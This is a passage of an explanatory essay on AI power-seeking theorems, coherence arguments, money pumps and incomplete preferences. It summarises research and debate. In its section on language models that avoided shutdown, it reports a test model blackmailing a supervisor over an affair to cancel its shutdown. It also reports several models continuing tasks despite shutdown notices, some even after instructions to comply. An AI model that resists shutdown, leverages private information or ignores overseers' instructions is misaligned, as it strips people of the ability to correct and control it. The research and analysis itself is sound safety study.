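The premise is plausible as a claim about algorithms. But an algorithm that can train a player to win after the swap can also train one to stay put before it. Better training makes it easier for developers to steer agents away from power as well as towards it. The majority in the theorem comes from counting reward settings, and developers don't choose theirs at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. They may be right, but none of their theorems supports this claim about the difficulty of design.

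The theorem also counts only permutations that stay within the set of allowed parameters. In a follow-up to the early theorems, TurnTrout points out that real reward functions depend on a few observed features, such as dots eaten or touchdowns scored. Most permutations of such a function would scatter rewards over states in patterns that no one would write down. Whether the majority result still holds then depends on the features.

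In his example, an agent can go left to two stopping places marked with triangles, or right to three marked with circles and stars. If the reward depends only on the shape, there are three weights to permute, and two thirds of the permutations favour going right, whereas the older theorems guaranteed only half. Features can also weaken the result. If the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead, there are just two weights to swap, so only half the permutations favour staying alive, however many ways there are of doing so.

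Turner also considers a StarCraft player whose reward is a weighted sum of the resources it holds at the end of a game. If at least one weight is positive, he expects training to produce a player that gathers the corresponding resource, and therefore survives. If all the weights are zero, the updates do nothing, and the untrained player quickly loses. If all of them are negative, the player learns to throw its resources away and has no incentive to avoid losing. The signs of the weights determine the outcome here, and permuting the weights adds nothing. Anyone who wants a competent player will choose positive weights, so the prediction that it will gather resources is a good one, but it depends on what developers want, not on what is true of most reward functions.

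### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try another way to extend the theorems to trained agents. They assume that training gives the agent a goal, represented as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's actions were the best available in the situations it met during training, so we can't tell from the training data which of these goals the agent has.

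Their example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earned reward for reaching a coin that always lay at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end" are both in the set. When researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent went to the end of the level instead of the coin.

Suppose an agent enters a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others lead only to states it never visited in training. The training data don't constrain the rewards of these states, so permuting them gives another goal in the set. If a goal in the set makes shutdown the best choice, we can swap the shutdown reward with the reward of a recurrent state, one the agent can keep returning to. Before the swap, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. After the swap, it can collect that reward repeatedly by carrying on, so shutdown is no longer the best choice. With n suitable recurrent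 states there are n such swaps, so by the retargetability theorem, ignoring ties, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit avoid shutdown, which is three quarters when n = 3.

A recurrent state is suitable if the agent's discounted visits to it add up to more than one. If the agent first reaches the state on the third step and can return every five steps, the sum exceeds one when the discount rate is above about 0.81. As the discount rate approaches 1, all reachable recurrent states become suitable.

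Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions openly, and two of them affect the result more than they may seem to. One is that rewards are never negative. The other, built into the model, is that the agent receives the shutdown reward only once, whereas in Turner and colleagues' eight-state layout it collects the reward for End forever. Suppose the only alternative to shutdown is a state where the agent can stay forever, and the discount rate is 0.99. Staying is then worth 100 times that state's reward. If the two rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the agent avoids shutdown 99.5 per cent of the time. If they are uniform between −1 and 1, the figure falls to 50 per cent, because the reward for staying is negative half the time.

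We also cannot always permute unvisited rewards freely. If the agent could have entered the unvisited region during training but never did, its behaviour rules out any goal that put an enormous reward there, because entering would have been the best choice under that goal. We can permute these rewards freely if nothing in the unvisited region was reachable during training, as when each level of a game is separate, or if the agent ignores later rewards when choosing its actions. An AI system that works on the same computers before and after deployment might not meet either condition.

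*The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on how AI agents treat human override, says the result moves the idealization from optimality to training-compatibility without removing it. That is a little generous, because the proof also assumes that the agent acts optimally for its learned goal in the new state. Someone who accepts Ngo's objection to optimal policies could raise it again here.

The most criticized assumption is that training picks a goal at random from the compatible set, with equal probabilities. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of finding an unattended pet albino snake. You could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. You have never faced this choice before, but you have learned not to steal, and that lesson carries over. If your past behaviour instead placed no limit on what you would do now, each extra option would make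 you less likely to walk away. Thorstad says leading AI systems also carry lessons over to new cases, by learning features such as "snake" and "theft", and that a model which declines to steal a garden snake will probably decline to steal an albino one.

The CoinRun agent learned the wrong goal, so good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee the intended goal, as Krakovna and Kramar feared. But the agent learned a simple goal that applied smoothly to new levels, not a random one from all the goals compatible with its training. Counting the compatible reward functions would have given almost no reason to expect this, so Thorstad is right to reject equal probabilities. However, his own inference, from reliable refusals in familiar cases to good behaviour in a shutdown that matters, requires the system to have learned the intended feature and not another that occurred alongside it in training.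 Thorstad accepts that current training may give models too little experience of shutdown requests, and that more of it could make them safer.

### Language models that avoided shutdown

Meanwhile, researchers have tested existing systems. Thorstad describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude 4 had access to fictional emails. From these it could infer that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

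He gives more detail about a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which he considers the most comprehensive so far. They asked thirteen leading models to solve a list of maths problems, using a command to request each new problem. Partway through, the model received a message that its next request would run a script to shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

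The researchers then added instructions to comply with shutdown. The rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When they told Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if it interrupted the task, the rate was still 67 per cent. It dropped to 2 per cent when they said that this instruction took priority over all others. Schlatter and colleagues concluded that resistance can arise, and can be difficult to eliminate, in some leading systems and situations.

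Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, followed this up with three leading models. The resistance disappeared entirely when they explained that the models could comply by continuing to request problems. It also disappeared when they explained that the model was being shut down because a more capable system was going to replace it. The second result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models were protecting themselves as a means to some further goal, because an agent with that motive would have more reason to resist when it learned that the shutdown was permanent.

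Thorstad finds the original result unsurprising, since the models had been told to complete a task and had no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He compares them to his dog, who picks up something disgusting on a walk because he wants it and drops it when asked. He also thinks most results for the twelve models other than Grok 4 could count as evidence against widespread resistance. This reading is too favourable to GPT-5 and o3, which resisted nearly every time until someone told them not to.

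These tests support the claim that some existing systems avoid shutdown in some circumstances. They do not confirm the power-seeking theorems, which have proofs and would be just as true if all thirteen models had allowed shutdown. An experiment could only support the bridging premises, and these tests provide little evidence about them. A premise about most reward functions concerns what would happen if developers trained many systems with rearranged rewards, but the thirteen models came from a few companies, which chose their rewards to make the models useful. Training that strengthens the habit of finishing tasks would lead to the same behaviour, and so would training on a large amount of text about machines that refuse to be switched off.

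To test the premise, researchers could hold an environment and a training algorithm fixed, train an agent on each permutation of a reward function, and count how many of the agents avoid shutdown. This is practical only for small environments, and it would not show which rewards developers will choose for large ones. According to *The Veto Variable*, researchers have measured power-seeking in gridworlds (simulated worlds made of a few squares), but it is an open question whether leading models represent shutdown as something to avoid.

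Nobody has to settle these questions before acting on the tests. The 72 per cent figure is a good reason for a company that wants to run Grok 4 unattended to check that the model can be interrupted.

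## What the coherence theorems prove

Another argument for expecting capable AI systems to pursue lasting goals is based on the coherence of their preferences, not on how they are trained. Agents with inconsistent preferences can throw away things they value, and the argument is that sufficiently capable AI systems will therefore behave like expected-utility maximizers.

### The argument in its common form

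The argument's first premise is that an agent can be exploited by some series of offers if it doesn't maximize expected utility. The second is that a sufficiently capable AI system won't be exploitable. If both are true, such a system will maximize expected utility, or at least act as if it did.

Omohundro (2007), in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, claimed that self-improvement leads AI systems to converge on an architecture from von Neumann's work on microeconomics. In his AGI-08 talk, he explained why with the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so travels in circles, spending time and energy without ending up better off. Competitors in a market and rival species in nature look for such weaknesses and exploit them, but this creates pressure to fix only the ones already being exploited. Omohundro expected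 a system that examines its own design to consider every possible weakness and remove each one unless the drawbacks of doing so are too great.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defends a more cautious version of Omohundro's claim. He holds that an agent that avoids a particular kind of self-defeating behaviour must look consistent in a corresponding respect, and that a large family of theorems supports this for different kinds of behaviour. He admits that perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, but argues that if a powerful AI system goes in circles on a problem too hard for it, humans won't notice either, so the system will look consistent to us. This version is easier to defend because it allows for inconsistencies that nobody can find.

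### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved the theorem behind Omohundro's argument in the 1940s. The theorem concerns preferences over gambles. A gamble is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a gamble with a probability of 1. X ≻ Y means that the agent prefers X to Y, and X ≽ Y means that it likes X at least as much as Y. The gamble pX + (1 − p)Z gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

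The theorem's hypotheses are four axioms. Suppose Clara is deciding how to spend an evening, and likes a concert best, then a film, then staying in.

| Axiom | Requirement | Clara's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both | Between the film and a meal out, she prefers one or is exactly indifferent |
| Transitivity | If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z | She picks the concert over the film and the film over staying in, so she picks the concert over staying in |
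| Independence | If X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z for any Z and any p between 0 and 1 | She picks the film over staying in, so she picks a coin toss between the film and the concert over a coin toss between staying in and the concert |
| Continuity | If X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z for some p and q between 0 and 1 | She gives up a certain film for a 99 per cent chance of the concert and a 1 per cent chance of staying in, but not if the chances are the other way round |

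An agent's preferences over gambles with finitely many outcomes satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any X and Y,

X ≽ Y exactly when Σ u(o) × p_X(o) ≥ Σ u(o) × p_Y(o)

where p_X(o) is the probability that X gives the outcome o, and the sums run over all outcomes.

### Building a utility function

To build Clara's utility function, we give the concert a utility of 1 and staying in a utility of 0. We then ask her to choose between the film for certain and a gamble that gives the concert with probability p and staying in otherwise. Suppose she takes the gamble when p is 0.9 and the film when p is 0.5. By completeness and continuity, there is a value of p at which she is indifferent. If that value is 0.7, the film gets a utility of 0.7.

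We can now predict choices that she has never made. Gamble X has a 20 per cent chance of the concert, a 50 per cent chance of the film and a 30 per cent chance of staying in. Gamble Y has a 60 per cent chance of the concert and a 40 per cent chance of staying in. The expected utility of X is 0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.55, and that of Y is 0.6, so she should pick Y.

The axioms explain why this works. Clara is indifferent between the film and the gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the concert, so by independence she won't mind if we replace the film in X with that gamble. X then becomes a 55 per cent chance of the concert and a 45 per cent chance of staying in. Y offers a better chance of the same prize, so she prefers it to the altered X, and by transitivity she prefers it to the original. The expected utility of any gamble is therefore the chance of the concert in a gamble between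 the concert and staying in that she likes equally well.

The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If staying in gets 20 and the concert gets 40, the film gets 34. X then has an expected utility of 31 and Y has 32, so Y still ranks above X. Clara doesn't need to have any of these numbers in her head.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. The administrator can spend $100,000 on a dialysis machine that saves three lives, or $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, he could save more lives by spending the money on the machine instead. If no such change would save more lives, we can describe him as putting a consistent price on a life, apart from options too large for his budget, even if he would find it shocking to name one.

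Someone who breaks an axiom has no utility function of this kind. The best-known example is the Allais paradox, which Yudkowsky gives in a slightly adapted form:

- Most people prefer a certain $1,000,000 to a 90 per cent chance of $5,000,000.
- Most people also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5,000,000 to a 50 per cent chance of $1,000,000.

If $0 has a utility of 0, $5,000,000 a utility of 1 and $1,000,000 a utility of v, the first preference requires v to be more than 0.9. The second requires 0.5v to be less than 0.45, which means v must be less than 0.9, so no utility function fits both. Together, the two preferences violate the independence axiom, because the second choice is the same as the first except that a coin toss beforehand might leave the person with nothing.

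### Savage, Dutch books and the complete class theorem

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took probabilities as given, while the statistician Leonard Savage derived them from the agent's preferences. In his 1954 theory, an agent ranks acts, which are rules that assign an outcome to every possible state of the world. If the ranking obeys his axioms, one of which requires it to be complete and transitive, the agent behaves as if it had a probability for every event and a utility for every outcome, and preferred acts with higher expected utility.

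Losses don't appear in Savage's theorem, and an online post, *Savage’s Axioms Make Dominated Acts Expected Utility Maxima*, argues that his axioms don't even guarantee that an agent will prefer an act that is better in every state. The axioms require infinitely many states. If we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, each has a probability of 0, although together they have a probability of 1. Suppose act A has a utility of 0 in every state and act B has a utility of 1/n in state n, so B is better in every state. But any finite set of states has a probability of 0, so we can ignore the first 999, and in the rest B's utility is at most 1/1,000. Ignoring more states makes this limit as small as we like, so B's expected utility is 0 and the agent is indifferent between A and B.

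Mathematicians can repair this by considering only some sets of states and using a stricter rule for adding up probabilities, though Savage wanted a theory that covered every set. The problem can't arise in a model with finitely many states, so it has little bearing on any particular machine. But it does show that obeying Savage's axioms isn't the same as never choosing a worse option.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. According to the Dutch book theorem, a bookmaker can get someone to accept one if and only if their degrees of belief break the rules of probability. Suppose you think that a coin has a 60 per cent chance of landing heads and a 70 per cent chance of landing tails. You will swap an apple for a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, because you value the promise at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. You then lose 0.2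 apples however the coin lands.

Less obvious mistakes have the same result. Suppose you will buy or sell these tickets, each of which pays £1 if it wins:

- 60p for "the train is late";
- 70p for "I miss my connection", with a refund if the train is on time;
- 20p for "the train is late and I miss my connection", which should cost 0.6 × 0.7, or 42p.

A bookmaker sells you ten of each of the more expensive tickets and buys ten of the 20p tickets from you. You lose £4 if the train is on time and £1 if it is late, whether or not you miss your connection.

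The Dutch book theorem assumes that you will bet on either side at the same price, which Yudkowsky admits is questionable. He treats it as shorthand for a longer argument that assumes only that you prefer more apples to fewer. Even so, the theorem constrains only beliefs. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A can still have beliefs that satisfy every rule of probability.

Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closer to the claim that agents who don't maximize expected utility lose out. It assumes each policy has a score in each state of the world. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. With finitely many states and actions, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes the expected score for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states.

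| | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Take an umbrella | 8 | 6 |
| Take nothing | 0 | 10 |
| Wear a heavy coat | 3 | 7 |

Tossing a coin to decide between the umbrella and nothing gives an average score of 4 in the rain and 8 in the dry, so it dominates the coat. The coat is also never the best choice, because the umbrella beats it if the chance of rain is above 1/6, and taking nothing beats it if the chance is below 1/2. Someone who takes the umbrella acts as if they think the chance of rain is at least 1/3.

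Yudkowsky calls this theorem "the real argument" for expected utility, and says he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. But the theorem assumes that the agent already has a complete numerical ranking of what could happen. It shows that, given such a ranking, an undominated agent acts as if it had probabilities.

### Representation theorems and money pumps

The results of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are representation theorems. They show that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be represented as maximizing expected utility, but they don't give a reason to satisfy the axioms. An agent that violates independence can't be represented this way, but it doesn't follow that the agent is worse off.

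A money-pump argument tries to give agents a reason to obey the axioms. Johan Gustafsson defines it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) as an argument that otherwise rational agents who break some requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for something they could have kept for free, even though they knew in advance what choices they would face. If there is a good argument of this kind for each axiom, the representation theorem then implies that rational agents' preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Arbital's reference page *Coherence theorems*, which predates the dispute over whether that name is accurate, uses it for both money-pump arguments and representation theorems.

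Gustafsson sets out to defend all four axioms, and thinks he has compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence. For continuity he has only an argument that is almost a money pump. Someone who violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, and the same penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance, or any smaller one. That is strange, but it isn't a full money pump, because the person gets a lower risk of disaster for each penny.

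His conclusion is also about rationality. He argues that people who break the axioms are irrational, which is different from predicting that a machine will obey them.

### A cycle of penny trades

The simplest money pump works against cyclic preferences. Gustafsson gives an example of how someone could come to have them. Dan can't taste the difference between coffee with one lump of sugar and coffee with two, or between two lumps and three. When he can't taste a difference, he prefers less sugar. But he can tell one lump from three, and he prefers three because he has a sweet tooth. He therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

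Dan has a cup with one lump of sugar. A waiter offers to swap it for a cup with three lumps for a penny, and Dan accepts. The waiter then offers a cup with two lumps for another penny, and Dan accepts because he prefers less sugar and can't taste the difference. For a third penny, the waiter offers a cup with one lump. Dan accepts, and now has what he started with but is 3p poorer. If the waiter repeats this a hundred times, Dan loses £3.

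### What the pump assumes

The waiter can take Dan's money only if Dan is willing to pay a penny for a cup he prefers. Gustafsson assumes that anyone who prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin, and so would pay some price for it, perhaps a tiny one. Yudkowsky adds that the penny can stand for anything Dan could have used, including the time he spends swapping cups.

Dan's preferences also have to stay the same throughout. He would escape if he decided halfway through that he didn't like sugar. Gustafsson replies that Dan would then have escaped by giving up his circular preferences, which the argument is meant to show he should do.

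The most important assumption is that Dan is myopic, meaning he considers each trade as if it were the last. Suppose instead that he knows there will be three offers and reasons backwards from the end, a method called backward induction. At the third offer, he would pay to swap two lumps for one. So if he accepts the second offer, he will end up with one lump, having paid 3p. If he refuses it, he keeps three lumps, which he prefers. He therefore accepts the first offer and refuses the second. He has paid a penny for a cup he likes better than the original, and nobody has exploited him.

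Gustafsson accepts this objection and uses a different pump, which he developed with the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. Dan again has a cup with one lump and knows all the offers in advance:

1. He can pay a penny to keep his cup, and the offers end.
2. If he refuses, he can swap his cup for one with two lumps, free of charge, and the offers end.
3. If he refuses that too, he can swap his cup for one with three lumps, also free of charge.

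At the last offer, Dan would take three lumps instead of one. He knows this, so at the second offer he is really choosing between two lumps and three, and he would take two. At the first offer, he is therefore choosing between one lump for a penny and two lumps for nothing. He pays the penny, although he could have kept his cup for free by refusing everything. Gustafsson extends the sequence until the agent pays over $1,000,000 at the start, provided that each small addition to the price leaves its preferences unchanged.

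This pump works on people who plan ahead, but it assumes a particular kind of planning. Dan could resolve at the start to refuse all three offers and stick to that, though at the last offer he would have to keep one lump even though he prefers three. Gustafsson rules this out by assuming that only the options still open to an agent should guide its choice, which he defends later in his book. The assumption matters more for AI systems than for people, because Dan might find it hard to keep such a resolution, but developers could perhaps build a system that reliably kept to its plans.

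Dan could also object that a cup he has needlessly paid for is not the same as the cup he started with, and that he likes it less than a cup with two lumps. He would then refuse to pay. Gustafsson answers that if we could distinguish outcomes as finely as we liked, no series of choices would count as irrational. He therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. So the argument needs a judgement about what it is reasonable to care about, which is difficult to make about coffee and more difficult to make for a machine.

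Foresight also defeats Yudkowsky's pump for independence, which uses the Allais choices. A coin toss will decide whether you get nothing or go on to a prize, and a switch sets the prize to either a certain $1,000,000 or a 90 per cent chance of $5,000,000. Before the toss, you pay a penny to move the switch to the larger prize. If you go on to the prize, you pay another penny to move it back. However the coin lands, you end up a penny or two worse off than if you had left the switch alone. But if you can predict that you would move the switch back, you have no reason to pay the first penny. Gustafsson thinks other pumps for independence do work. *On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, argues that agents can drop the axiom without becoming irrational or exploitable.

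### The premises that AI adds

These results are about agents whose preferences we already know. To conclude that a capable AI system will maximize expected utility, someone has to add several bridging premises:

1. **The system has preferences that its choices could frustrate.** AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that the arguments don't apply to anything without them. A network that had learned rules of conduct and never planned towards outcomes, as Ngo imagined, might not qualify.
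2. **Its preferences are complete.** Gustafsson's pumps for the other axioms assume this, and whether his pump for completeness works is in dispute.
3. **Breaking an axiom would cost it something, even if it looks ahead and can commit itself to a plan.** No one has a pump with a guaranteed loss for continuity.
4. **The costly situations will arise, or something will remove the weakness before they do.** Being open to exploitation costs nothing if nobody knows the system's preferences and can make the right offers.
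5. **Obeying the axioms is the cheapest way to avoid the loss.** The system could instead keep to its plans, refuse strange trades or accept an occasional small loss.
6. **The outcomes are described narrowly enough for the conclusion to rule something out.** Otherwise, as in Dan's objection, almost any behaviour could count as maximizing expected utility.

Omohundro argues for the fourth and fifth premises in his account of self-improvement. *AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of his paper, replies that the theorem doesn't imply that an AI system will be driven to become an expected-utility maximizer, and notes that he admits real agents can only be approximately rational.

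Some evidence suggests that companies can survive competition despite inconsistent preferences. Suppose one director of a company prefers plan A to B to C, another prefers B to C to A, and a third prefers C to A to B. By majority vote, the board prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, like Dan with his coffee. Many companies in competitive markets have boards that decide by majority vote, and few seem to go bankrupt by swapping plans in circles. Either ruinous offers are rare, or voting has advantages that outweigh the risk.

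Omohundro could answer that an AI system, unlike a board, might be able to rewrite itself. But to break the circle, a system like Dan would have to drop one of its three preferences, for example by coming to prefer one lump to three. The new version would then pay to swap three lumps for one, which is a worse cup by the old version's preferences. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how often the system expects to meet the waiter.

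## Whether avoiding exploitation requires complete preferences

Completeness, the axiom that an agent prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them, is the most disputed premise needed to predict that capable AI systems will maximize expected utility. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that an agent can have incomplete preferences without ever losing anything as a result. If he is right, the pressure to avoid losses doesn't turn every capable agent into an expected-utility maximizer.

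### The missing theorem

Thornley argued against a claim that writers on AI safety had repeated for about fifteen years. The claim is that there are "coherence theorems" which state that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to pursue a dominated strategy, one that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

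None of the theorems people cite shows that avoiding exploitation requires complete preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems don't mention losses, and neither does Cox's theorem, which is about when degrees of belief behave like probabilities. Dutch book theorems constrain only beliefs, and Wald's complete class theorem assumes a complete and transitive ranking.

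The claim seems to have begun with Omohundro's 2007 paper. He set out to derive the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities, without assuming the axioms. Thornley points out that the derivation omits completeness, and so treats any ranking without cycles as if it put all the options in a single order. It also omits continuity. For gambles, Omohundro says he is simplifying a 1987 paper by Green, which assumes every axiom except independence.

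Money-pump arguments do connect the axioms to losses, but they aren't theorems, because they rely on assumptions about how agents make decisions.

Some readers thought Thornley was quibbling. One welcomed the case against completeness but wished he hadn't accused everyone who had ever mentioned coherence theorems of a mistake. Another called "there are no coherence theorems" needlessly strong. Thornley replied that people can use the name however they like, but are wrong to say that a theorem with the content above exists or that any of the cited theorems is an example. Whether someone could now prove such a theorem matters much more than the name, and Eliezer Yudkowsky said he could do it in a few lines. His attempt depends on what happens to agents with incomplete preferences when someone offers them trades.

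### A tie that a dollar doesn't break

Suppose Ella can have either of two pots, each holding ten dollar bills. She doesn't prefer one to the other, but if someone adds a bill to one pot, she will take that pot, which shows that she was indifferent. Now suppose she can have a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album. Again she prefers neither, but adding a dollar to the egg doesn't make her prefer it. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out. If Ella has to choose, she will choose something, perhaps at random, so a single choice can't show whether she has a gap or is indifferent.

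We can picture a gap by giving Ella two scores for each option, one for money and one for memories. She prefers one option to another only if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. The egg scores higher on money and the album scores higher on memories, and an extra dollar doesn't change that, so she prefers neither. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006) gives a general result of this kind. If we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms, a set of expected-utility functions represents the agent's preferences instead of a single one.

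No single utility function can represent Ella's preferences. It would have to give the album the same utility as both the egg alone and the egg with a dollar. The egg would then have the same utility with or without the dollar, but she prefers it with the dollar.

### The pump and the policy that blocks it

Ella starts with the egg and a dollar (A). She knows in advance that someone will offer to swap them for the album (B) and, if she accepts, will then offer to swap the album for the egg without the dollar (A-minus). She has a gap between A and B and another between B and A-minus, so her preferences allow both swaps. If she makes both, she ends up with A-minus when she could have kept A. If she decides each time by tossing a coin, this happens a quarter of the time.

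Her preferences never require her to accept either swap, whereas Dan, who had circular preferences about sugar in his coffee, had to pay his penny. Philosophers call Ella's case a non-forcing money pump. Thornley proposes that an agent in her position follow a policy:

*Never take anything you like less than an option you have already refused.*

Once Ella has given up the egg and the dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. She has no preference between the album and the egg alone, so refusing doesn't leave her with something she likes less.

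Thornley proves that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it works out what it would do later before it acts now. Suppose the agent turns down A to reach a choice between B and C, and the policy forbids B because B is worse than A. Following the policy would go against the agent's preferences only if it liked C less than B. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looks ahead wouldn't have turned down A for a choice between two worse options.

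One drawback of the policy is that the agent's choices depend on what it has turned down, which it has to remember. Ella must refuse the egg alone, but a twin with the same preferences who had only ever owned the album could accept it. The policy can also fail after unforeseen events. Suppose Ella swaps for the album, a fire unexpectedly destroys it, and the insurer offers her the egg alone or nothing. Both are worse than what she gave up, so the policy forbids both and she needs an exception. Thornley responds that losses due to ignorance or poor reasoning don't reveal a defect in an agent's preferences. That is fair, since unforeseen events can also leave an expected-utility maximizer worse off than it might have been.

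A commenter observed that Thornley had replaced one assumption about preferences with several others, about foresight, backward induction and keeping to a particular policy. Thornley agreed. To the commenter, this suggested that nearly all advanced agents will have some simple property worth calling "coherence". The commenter also thought that an agent with one gap in its preferences hardly differs from an expected-utility maximizer. Thornley replied that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that an agent with many gaps may behave quite differently from a maximizer.

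### Yudkowsky's construction

Yudkowsky's proposed theorem combines two kinds of swap with Wald's complete class theorem. If your preferences are circular, he will charge you a penny for each step around the circle. If you can't compare two goods, he will swap them in whichever direction helps to complete such a circle, and he doesn't expect you to object, since you have no preference between them. On this argument, only agents with complete and transitive preferences avoid exploitation, and Wald's theorem then applies to them.

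Thornley objected that the penny trades rule out only cycles, while transitivity requires more. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C, violates transitivity without having a cycle. Another commenter found a money pump for this case. The agent starts with C, pays a dollar for B and another dollar for A, then accepts one dollar to go back to C, which leaves it with C and a dollar poorer.

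Thornley accepted that pump, but pointed out that the agent could instead have a gap between A and C. The commenter then proposed another pump, in which the agent chooses between A and C. Sometimes it will pick C, then pay a penny to move up to B and another to reach A, which it could have had for nothing at the start. Thornley answered that an agent that knows the offers in advance will see that choosing C leads to A minus two pence, and will choose A.

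His reply was a policy under which the agent may swap goods it can't compare, but refuses any swap that would leave it with something worse than an option it has turned down.

Yudkowsky then asked for an example of something powerful that steers the future, isn't dominated and yet can't be viewed as maximizing expected utility. He said anyone can point to a rock and say the theorem doesn't apply because the rock has no preferences. Thornley answered that we can represent a rock as indifferent between everything, which makes its preferences complete. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent with Ella's preferences over A, A-minus and B. Wald's proof gives each policy a list of numerical scores and uses the geometry of those lists to find probabilities under which the policy maximizes its expected score. Without completeness, no single utility function can supply the scores, so the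 proof doesn't apply.

This answers the claim to have a proof, but Yudkowsky wanted to see what the agent would do. Another commenter described an agent that owns apples and bananas, accepts only trades that don't reduce its number of either, and follows Thornley's policy. The commenter asked how an expected-utility maximizer would outcompete it, and no one in the exchange answered. Incomplete preferences also needn't make an agent refuse obvious bargains. Someone who can't compare an apple with a banana can still trade the apple for a banana and $10,000.

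Thornley concedes it could well be true that anyone who builds the most powerful agent they can, without understanding how it works, will get something close to an expected-utility maximizer, a concession that matters for forecasting. He disputes the further claim that an agent that doesn't start out as one will later turn itself into one to avoid being exploited.

### Four offers to an owner of an egg

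Gustafsson agrees that the two-swap pump is a poor way to exploit anyone, since the exploiter may end up having only traded an album for an egg. But he thinks he can build a pump that forces agents with gaps to pay. He first argues that if Ella makes both swaps, her mistake must be the first one, because the second isn't a mistake. By the second swap she can no longer have the egg with the dollar, and what she gave up is a sunk cost. Only the options still open to her should guide her choice, and she prefers neither of them. Since whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent in fact does afterwards, he concludes that the first swap is irrational even if she would have stopped there.

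This gives him a principle of precaution. Under it, an agent should not turn down an option in favor of a later choice that might leave them with a worse version of it, unless that choice might also get them something they prefer. Ella, who still has the egg and a dollar, now learns that she will get up to four offers, which end if she accepts one.

1. She can pay a small fee to keep what she has.
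2. She can pay a larger fee to keep it.
3. She can swap it for the album.
4. She can swap it for a slightly damaged album.

If neither the fees nor the damage is large enough to give her a preference between the egg and the album, then at the fourth offer she might take the damaged album or keep the egg. At the third offer, refusing could therefore leave her with the damaged album and can't get her anything she prefers to the undamaged album, so she accepts as a precaution. This means that at the second offer she might either pay the larger fee to keep the egg or refuse and end up with the album. At the first offer, refusing could therefore lead her to pay the larger fee and can't get her anything she prefers to keeping the egg for the smaller fee, so she pays the smaller fee. She could have kept the egg without paying anything by refusing all four offers.

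Thornley's policy blocks this pump as well. Once Ella has refused the smaller fee, she won't pay the larger one, and once she has refused the undamaged album, she won't take the damaged one. She ends up with either her original property or the undamaged album. The dispute therefore depends on whether she may let past offers guide her, and Gustafsson denies that she may. He considers the reply that she could be certain of following some tie-breaking rule, and says this would block his argument only if breaking the rule would be irrational.

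Gustafsson also rejects the resolute strategy of sticking to a plan even when a later choice goes against one's preferences, which could have saved Dan. But Ella doesn't act against her preferences, because she only has to pick one of two things when she prefers neither. He can still object that she has no reason to care about the sunk cost. That may be a good reason to doubt that her policy is rational, but it doesn't show that a machine wouldn't follow it. Developers could build the policy in, or the machine could adopt it because agents that follow it lose less.

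### John, David and the pizza

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that an agent with gaps in its preferences has a reason to fill them. Wentworth had earlier argued that we can view such an agent as a committee whose members each have a veto. The 2023 paper uses the example of a committee of two, John and David, who must share a pizza.

| | Cheese | Mushroom | Pepperoni | Anchovy | Sausage |
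|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John's utility | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| David's utility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

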